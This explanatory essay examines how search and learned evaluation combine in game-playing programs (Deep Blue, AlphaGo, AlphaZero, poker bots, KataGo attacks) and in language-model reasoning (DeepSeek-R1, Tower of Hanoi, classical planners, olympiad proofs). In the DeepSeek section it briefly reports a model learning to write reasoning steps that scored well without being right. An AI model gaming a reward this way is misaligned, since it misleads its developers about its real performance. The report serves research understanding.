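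### What guidance changes

Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. Someone who knows how to solve a simple equation goes straight to the answer without exploring any branches. Newell and Simon thought intelligence has to prevent the number of possibilities to search from growing exponentially.

Good guidance would let a program search further ahead, but the number of positions would still grow exponentially with depth. If a program could reliably pick out the three most promising moves in each position, looking 12 half-moves ahead would lead to 3^12, or about 530,000, final positions. At Deep Blue's speed, it could examine them in three thousandths of a second. Looking 40 half-moves ahead would take the same program about 1,900 years.

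Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this shortcut can miss the best move, and the risk compounds with each step. If the right move is among the three 95% of the time, independently at each step, the search keeps a line of 12 correct moves only 54% of the time.

Combinatorial explosion is therefore a strong argument against expecting AGI to come from faster blind search, but a weak one against search with a good evaluation function. How much search is enough also depends on the problem. Newell and Simon doubted that brute force would ever produce good chess, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion by combining great speed with a detailed evaluation function. In a passage that appears in *Alpha Beta*, a reference page on chess programming, McCarthy later wrote that such programs rely on chess having relatively few useful branches and that the same ideas were inadequate for Go.

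The calculations are the same whether the evaluation function comes from a person or from a machine's own experience. Lighthill assumed people would supply it because chess programs worked that way in 1972, although Arthur Samuel's checkers program had been adjusting its own evaluation function since the 1950s.

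## Game-playing programs with and without search

In board games, researchers can measure how much stronger a trained neural network plays when combined with a search program than when it chooses moves directly. This experiment is hard to run anywhere else. The results also suggest how far a better network can do without search.

IBM's Deep Blue got most of its strength from search, using 480 chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Its designers wrote the evaluation function, trying to include everything that chess books teach about judging a position, and added terms to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers.

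This approach failed in Go, partly because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. The larger obstacle was the evaluation function. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found hand-written rules that judged Go positions well, so programs had to learn to do it.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). To judge a position, they played many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counted the wins. This brought them to the level of strong amateurs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to MCTS.

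The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, learned from the results, and won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized their results because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on one position from each of 30 million games of self-play, and the errors on training and new positions became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

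During a game, AlphaGo's search repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. *Expansion.* It may add a new position there and store the policy network's probabilities for the moves that follow.
3. *Evaluation.* It scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end.
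4. *Backup.* It adds this score to the running average of every move on the path.

The selection step decides where the effort goes. At each position the program picks the move *a* with the highest score:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))
```

*Q* is the average result of the move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which grows with *P*, the policy network's probability for the move, and shrinks with *N*, the number of visits to that move. The constant *c* was 5 in AlphaGo's match against the European champion Fan Hui.

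Suppose that a position has three legal moves and the search has visited it 100 times, so the square root is 10:

| Move | Average result Q | Probability P | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.70 | 79 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.28 | 19 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The search visits C next, although the policy network gave it only a 2% chance. If that visit returns +0.60, C's average rises to 0.40 and its score to 0.65, so the search visits C again. If it returns −0.60, C's average falls to zero and its score to 0.25, so the search visits B instead.

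When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A move with few visits can have a high average because of one lucky evaluation, whereas a move gets many visits only if it continues to score well.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy network that imitated people than when it used the one improved through self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had been trained to concentrate on a single best one.

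### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same figure.

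A program that only followed the policy network would almost never have played it, and a small search would probably have missed it too. The formula above gives an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 a bonus of only 0.005 after 100 visits to the position, and 0.16 after 100,000. The search must therefore be large to try such a move at all, and it will explore the move further only if the results are good.

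Move 37 is a clear case of search overriding a learned prediction, but the prediction was about what people play, not about what wins. The search also relied partly on a learned network, the value network, to score the positions it reached. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, which Google DeepMind also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The bonus directs little of the search to moves that the policy network rates as unlikely, including an opponent's replies, so it may have left AlphaGo poorly prepared for Lee's move.

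### The same network, with and without search

Silver and colleagues also switched off parts of AlphaGo and had the resulting versions play each other. They report the results as Elo ratings. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
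| Search with the policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Search with the policy network and fast games | 2416 |
| Search with both networks and fast games | 2890 |
| The same, spread over many machines | 3140 |

Search added almost 1,400 points to the policy network. The network alone was already stronger than Pachi, the best open-source Go program, which simulated hundreds of thousands of games per move. But without search, the network was still about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone, the best commercial program.

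DeepMind repeated the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a rating of 3,055 for its network when it plays its most probable move, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one. No one could confirm those odds by playing games between the two, so the exact gap means little, but search clearly still made a large difference to a much better network.

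The raw network's rating also supports the other side of the argument, because it is only 89 points below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Two years of better training had made up for nearly all the strength that search added in 2015.

That training depended on search, however. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's preferences and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which gave it better targets in the next round. The training procedure reduces

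```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²
```

*v* is the network's forecast of the result, and *z* the actual result. The second term is small when the network's move probabilities *p* match the probabilities *π* from the search. The last term keeps the network's weights *θ* from growing too large. So the 3,055-point network chose moves without search, but it had first learned from 29 million games in which search chose every move.

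Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long forced capturing sequences that can cross the whole board. Surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero mastered them only well after it had learned subtler ideas. A person can follow a ladder by repeating one simple step, but for a network that evaluates the whole board at once, ladders may be harder to learn than shape or influence.

### Fewer positions, or more training

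AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess it played the engine Stockfish, which searched with alpha-beta pruning and an evaluation function written by people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won their match while searching 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

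This shows how valuable good guidance is, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero did less computing, because running a large neural network on one position takes several orders of magnitude more work than a traditional evaluation function. Stockfish's developers later combined the two approaches by adding a small neural network that runs quickly enough for a very fast search. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), this again made Stockfish the strongest chess engine, and it still relied on alpha-beta pruning.

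Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game in which players place stones to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during games. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position, at which point the program was using the network alone.

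Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training. He explains the result by noting that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

If *T* is the compute used for training and *S* is the total compute used for search over all the games the program will ever play, then training ten times as much and searching one-fifteenth as much changes the total from *T* + *S* to 10*T* + *S*/15. The new total is lower when *S* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. More training is therefore the better choice for a program that millions of people will use every day, and more search is better for one that has to solve a few very hard problems.

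These numbers come from a small game in which the best programs reached perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros on Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength also rose steadily with training computation. That supports the steady improvement with training, but not the one-to-fifteen trade-off. Jones's training also included a 64-position search before every move, so he was trading search during training against search during play.

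### Poker, where a position has no fixed value

Chess and Go players can see the whole board. In poker, the hidden cards cause a problem for search beyond the number of possibilities. If one player in rock-paper-scissors secretly chooses first, the value of having chosen rock depends on how often that player chooses rock, because an opponent who expects it will choose paper. The position has no value independent of the player's strategy, so a search program cannot stop there and assign a score, as it can in chess.

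Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It calculated a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a more detailed one for the situations that arose in play. In January 2017 it defeated four specialists over 120,000 hands. Preparing it took about three million hours of processor time.

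Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, found a way to stop the search early. At that point, the program lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, each of which gives the position a different value, so the program must find a plan that does well against all of them. A program using this method on an ordinary four-core processor beat two earlier top programs. Brown and colleagues write that a program this strong would previously have required a supercomputer.

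Brown later used the idea in Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Its training cost less than $150, compared with roughly $100,000 for Libratus. Search accounts for only part of that saving, because the training algorithms had also improved.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's attempt to build a chess program that does not search during play. The researchers took ten million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network predicts a value for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without examining any replies.

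It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorized the answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, where AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero played both with and without search:

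| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | — |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | — | 2711 |

Search with just 400 simulations per move raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points. The transformer finished 412 rating points behind the engine used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in more than their use of search. For instance, the transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a repetition is about to make the game a draw.

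In chess, Leela's network without search played almost as well as AlphaZero with search, just as AlphaGo Zero's network without search had almost equalled the older AlphaGo with search in Go. Adding search made both newer networks stronger.

Tests on chess puzzles understate how useful search is. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a better training method let the transformer match AlphaZero with search on 10,000 puzzles. In the later tournament paper, the transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero 95.6%, but AlphaZero's rating was 171 points higher, enough to score about 73% in games between them. Puzzles have clear solutions and last only a few moves, while a full game gives a program many more chances to make a losing mistake.

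The transformer plays without search, but it learned from labels that Stockfish produced by searching. Stockfish searched ahead for a twentieth of a second to produce each of the 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The network compresses the results into its weights, so it can estimate in one step what a search would have found. DeepMind did the searching once, before the first game, instead of at every move. Without search, Stockfish's labels would have been much worse, and the network would have played much worse as a result.

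More recent searchless players also have their origins in search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. In one test, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, who was well below grandmaster level. BT4 belongs to a family of networks that learned from self-play with MCTS.

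"Without search" also means only that no search runs outside the network. A network with many layers might still learn to look a few moves ahead internally, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela project, mentions research on lookahead inside the project's earlier models. The paper also describes a fortress, a position where the weaker side has a defence that its opponent can never break through, as a case where learned judgement may be more useful than search. Searching further ahead in a fortress mostly reveals more harmless moves, but the project's network evaluated one such position as a draw and found the only move that held the draw.

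### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Search helps less when the evaluation it relies on is wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the stones as safe until they can no longer be saved.

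The attack still worked when the researchers increased KataGo's search to ten million visits per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. The likely reason is that MCTS depends on the program's neural networks. If the value network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, averaging more of these ratings repeats the error. The policy network also gives little weight to moves that would rescue stones rated as safe, so the search seldom tries them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

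KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers:

- Against the version of December 2023, a new attacker won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.
- Against the version of May 2024, which had also trained on positions from the newer attacks, another attacker won 56% at 65,536 visits.

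The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, since the original attack had won more often. But newly trained attackers overcame all three kinds of defence the researchers tried, including a different network design. People can easily play the critical positions correctly.

An Elo rating would not have revealed any of this, since it measures results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. A program can be far better than any person in ordinary games and still have a weakness that a determined opponent can find. Forecasters who extrapolate from average scores therefore have reason to examine the cases that the average leaves out.

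### What the games provide

Games have exact rules and a clear winner, which most other problems lack. They are also easier to practise. A program such as AlphaGo Zero can play 29 million games against itself, always facing an opponent about as strong as it is. Practice on this scale isn't possible for a task such as persuading a parent to stop driving.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions in its search, instead of relying on a copy of the rules. It still had the advantages of plentiful games to learn from and a score at the end of each.

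To train its chess transformer, DeepMind needed a search program that was already superhuman to label billions of examples. Developers can copy this method wherever such a program exists, but none exists for most of the tasks in a definition of AGI. For those tasks, a network would have to get its examples from people or from its own attempts.

Hassabis thinks real invention requires more than AlphaGo's Move 37. He writes that an AGI would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it. AlphaGo's training could not have rewarded inventing a game, because it scored only who won.

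## Search and symbolic methods combined with language models

Most tasks have no equivalent of Stockfish for a network to learn from, but developers can still improve a language model's answers by using more computation, called inference-time compute, on each question. They can generate many separate answers, have an outside program build a tree of partial solutions, or train the model to write one long chain of thought.

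### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that fifty independent attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Something still has to identify the right answer among the fifty. A perfect checker, such as a proof checker for formal proofs, does this at once. Without a checker, picking an answer at random succeeds 5% of the time, which is no better than making a single attempt. Taking the most common answer helps if the wrong answers all differ. But if the model makes the same mistake in 20% of its attempts, that mistake will nearly always be the most common answer.

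An imperfect checker also limits the gain from drawing more answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 51% of the accepted answers are then right, and drawing more doesn't change that proportion.

Repeated attempts also help less when they fail for the same reason. A 5% success rate across many problems could mean that the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, in which case making fifty attempts at each problem would solve no more of them than making one.

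The Chinese company DeepSeek gives real figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper about its reasoning model of that name. They come from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students:

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 79.8% |
| Most common answer of 64 | 13.4% | 86.7% |
| At least one right answer in 64 | — | 90.0% |

The competition's two papers contain 30 problems, so R1 apparently failed three of them 64 times in a row. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 79.8% chance of success, two attempts per problem would have been enough to reach 96%.

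### A tree of partial solutions

A program outside the language model can keep a list of partial solutions, ask the model to suggest and rate next steps, and decide which partial solution to extend. If one looks bad, the program can go back to another it left earlier. A method from 2023 called tree of thoughts works this way.

Checking each step separately could save a great deal of work. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 74% of the time. It gets all ten right in about 5% of attempts, so it needs about 20 complete attempts, or 200 steps, to produce one correct solution. With a perfect checker for single steps, it would repeat only the failed steps and need about 14 steps in all.

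DeepSeek tried to build a step-by-step reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution, before it settled on another method for R1. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Labels from other models were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The language model also learned to write steps that scored well without being right, a problem known as reward hacking.

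DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the search method AlphaGo used. It had the model divide its answers into parts, used a value network to guide a search through them, and trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found. It hoped that repeating this cycle would improve both, as it had in Go.

DeepSeek's tree search had two problems. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, far more than the legal moves in a Go position, so the tree grows much faster. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could expand, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train the value network to judge unfinished text well enough, and a poorly guided search produces poor examples for the next round of training.

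This is one company's experience from the early stages of one project, and DeepSeek warns against concluding that the methods can't work. Its step-by-step reward model was good at choosing among finished answers, and MCTS could also improve answers when paired with a value network trained in advance. But DeepSeek failed to reproduce the cycle in which search and network keep improving each other.

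### One long chain of thought

The method that worked for DeepSeek was simpler. To train R1-Zero, the first version of the model, it drew 16 answers to each question and had a program check the final result, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. It gave no examples of how to reason and did not score the steps. Each answer received an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely:

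```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and rewards are 1 or 0, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The training therefore works only if the starting model already succeeds sometimes, and DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement when it started from smaller models.

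During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model began to check its work, try alternatives and go back after a mistake.

During training, DeepSeek drew 16 answers and kept what worked, which is sampling with a checker done before anyone asks the model a question. AlphaGo Zero's training similarly put the results of search into a network's weights.

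A long chain of thought can make better use of tokens than separate attempts. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 and solved 24.7%. Sixteen GPT-4o answers total about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 answer, but voting among them hardly raised GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the change in R1-Zero during training is better evidence for the method.

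### Is backtracking in a text search?

A chain of thought that backtracks from a dead end does much of what a search program does. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often begins such a change of direction with "wait" or "alternatively".

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) goes further and interprets Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about stacks of blocks as a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. In this case the model works down through a tower to the block it needs. The evidence comes partly from summaries of the chain of thought that the model itself generates, so it shows how the reasoning reads and may not show how the model reached its answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has found that chains of thought don't always correspond to what a model does, according to Marcus, in *A Knockout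 Blow for LLMs?*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzle simulators to check every intermediate solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, it never found the right solution, and often stayed with an early mistake until it had used up its tokens.

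It seems fair to call this search, but the language model controls it poorly. The model has to learn when to stop, unlike a conventional program, which stops when the goal test succeeds.

### Teaching small networks to search

Experiments with small networks show more clearly what training can do, because the researchers control all the training data. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from perfect solutions or from messy attempts. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 49 from 3, 5, 8 and 20 by computing 3 × 8 = 24, 24 + 20 = 44 and 44 + 5 = 49.

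"Stream of Search" compares two language models of the same design, each with 250 million parameters. One was trained on text records of 500,000 searches by twelve simple search programs, including the dead ends and backtracking. Only about 57% of these searches found a solution. The other model was trained on 500,000 perfect solutions to the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on the searches solved 51.27%, while the model trained on perfect solutions solved 25.73%.

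The model trained on perfect solutions had to get every step right the first time, because its training data contained no examples of recovering from an error. The searching model also wrote more text for each problem, so some of its advantage probably came from extra inference-time compute. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the searching models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve programs could solve.

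Countdown is small enough that an ordinary program could try every sequence of moves almost instantly. Four numbers allow six pairs and four operations, or 24 first moves, followed by 12 second moves and 4 third moves, for a total of 1,152 sequences. The result shows that a network can learn to search in text, but not that this is an efficient way to solve the puzzle.

Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a network can search internally, without writing out intermediate steps. Each problem was a map of points joined by one-way links. The network was given the links, a start and a goal, and had to output the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Simple proofs involve the same task, with statements such as "if Alice is a mammal, she has fur" as the links.

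Performance depended heavily on the training data. In random maps, the goal is usually obvious after looking one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly even on maps that required only five steps of lookahead. A network trained on maps that required short and long lookahead equally often was almost perfect.

Kim and He then worked out how the trained network did it. The network used a search algorithm in which each layer joined paths that the previous layer had found. If one layer has recorded that A leads to B and B leads to C, the next can record that A leads to C. The network does this for every point at once instead of trying moves in sequence, so the set of points it can reach may double at each layer.

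But as the maps grew, the share of training runs in which the networks learned the task fell towards zero. On maps of up to 31 points, bigger networks showed no clear tendency to learn it with less training. Letting the network write out its steps made the task easier, but larger maps were still hard to learn.

These networks were tiny compared with commercial models, and Kim and He acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. They also trained the networks only to predict the next correct step, whereas reasoning models get further training that rewards solving whole problems. The sensitivity to training data may be the more general finding. Ordinary text may contain many short inferences but few that require looking twenty steps ahead, so a model could learn shortcuts from it without learning to search.

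### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence that reasoning models can't plan comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models and to similar models without reasoning, and collected 25 answers at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped at moderate sizes, but beyond some point every model failed almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but hardly ever with eight (255 moves).

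Near the point of failure, the models wrote shorter chains of thought even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a deep limitation, because following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. But it also suggests that this puzzle isn't mainly a test of search, since a solver who knows the algorithm has only one correct move at each step and just has to make a long series of moves without error.

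Lawsen (2025) raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people had to cross a river under certain restrictions, in a boat that held three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but Apple's test still marked the models wrong for failing to do it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all their programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials.

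His claim that the models ran out of space is weaker. He estimates that Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so he has to assume that models cut their answers short before reaching it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the claim by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

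The same team repeated the river puzzle using only solvable cases. Gemini solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, where a solver can repeat a simple routine. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work and the solver has to search for one.

Accumulating errors explain part of the Hanoi result. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the test with shuffled disk labels, so that a memorized answer would not work, and found that accuracy fell along the curve expected from many small random errors. But a fixed error rate per move can't be the whole explanation. At a fixed rate, a model that solved the seven-disk puzzle 80% of the time should solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes about twice as many moves, 64% of the time (0.8²). Claude's success rate fell almost to zero, so either errors must become more frequent as the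 puzzle grows or the model must change its approach.

An outside program can suppress such errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with over a million moves and no mistakes. It gave a language model one move at a time and collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes, *k*. If each vote is independently right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

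```
1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)
```

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves. A puzzle with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the system would finish without a mistake 34% of the time. A lead of four votes would raise this to 99%. Voting works well here because the programmer can divide the task into small steps in advance, which DeepSeek could not do for general reasoning.

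### When the model writes its own program

Some of these results are old, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ran a related test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They hid a formula made of many terms, each of which can flip the answer between 0 and 1. The model received the terms found so far and a new set of examples, and had to work out the next term. To see that term's effect, the model first had to cancel the flips caused by all the earlier terms, so the calculation grew longer at every step.

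Without tools, the models' chance of finding the next term fell sharply as the list grew. Koplow and colleagues supplied the correct earlier terms each time, so earlier mistakes can't explain the drop. The newest models were almost perfect when they could write and run code.

The collapse would also defeat a tree search that used the model to suggest steps. Such a search can make up for a model that is often wrong, but not for one that almost never suggests the right step. If γ is the chance that the model suggests a correct next step, a search with a perfect checker needs an average of 1/γ suggestions per step, which is two when γ is 50% and a million when γ is one in a million.

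One objection to the Apple tests is that many people also fail at eight disks. Gary Marcus answers that people invented computers for precisely this kind of task, and that an AGI should be at least as reliable as a conventional algorithm. Koplow's result partly meets this demand, because a language model with a code interpreter can use conventional algorithms. But this combination is a neuro-symbolic system, even though the model wrote the symbolic part. Marcus adds that models don't always write reliable code.

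### Language models against classical planners

Language models can be compared directly with symbolic AI on planning tasks. A classical planner, which is a symbolic program, works from a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found that even the best of the models did not plan robustly.

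Newer models produced a different result. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks based on eight task types from a 2023 planning competition. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The last column shows results for tasks in which random strings replace every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck", so that the names give the language models no hints. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

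| Tasks solved out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running lifts | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
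| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, or 152 with random names. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none with random names, and GPT-3.5 solved none at all. Some of the successful plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry out long sequences.

The models may still recognize familiar puzzles. Even with random names, Gemini often identified Sokoban and three other puzzle types from their structure in its chain of thought. But on the four types it never identified, it still solved all but a few of the tasks it had solved before the names were randomized. It also used known strategies where they existed. In the block tasks, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which needs hardly any search.

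The two systems have nearly equal totals, but their scores differ widely on some types of task. Gemini does best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, while the planner has a clear lead with rovers and boxes. Since a program can check any plan, a user could run both systems on every task and keep whichever plan works. That would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks (the sum of the higher score in each row), a much larger improvement than replacing the planner with Gemini.

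The planner is also cheaper to run, because it uses a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, while a language model needs a cluster of graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the user needs the shortest plan. Proving that a plan is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, so a language model's confidence in its answer is not enough.

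### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, allowed a similar comparison over two years. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered two hybrid systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with an AlphaZero-style search for proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to suggest points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program to deduce everything that followed from them.

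AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. At least for problems of this kind, better training had made the formal language and its proof search unnecessary. However, Google DeepMind said that Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers.

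The Olympiad results also complicate the Apple findings. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the failures on simple puzzles with these medals and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in one attempt in May 2026. Its writer concludes that scientists are far from agreeing on what the models are doing.

Formal proof is still useful when no jury will grade the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Experts would need a long time to read so many manuscripts, but Lean can check a formal proof automatically. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. A finished proof also doesn't show whether the model found it by searching with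 Lean or wrote an informal proof and then translated it into Lean.

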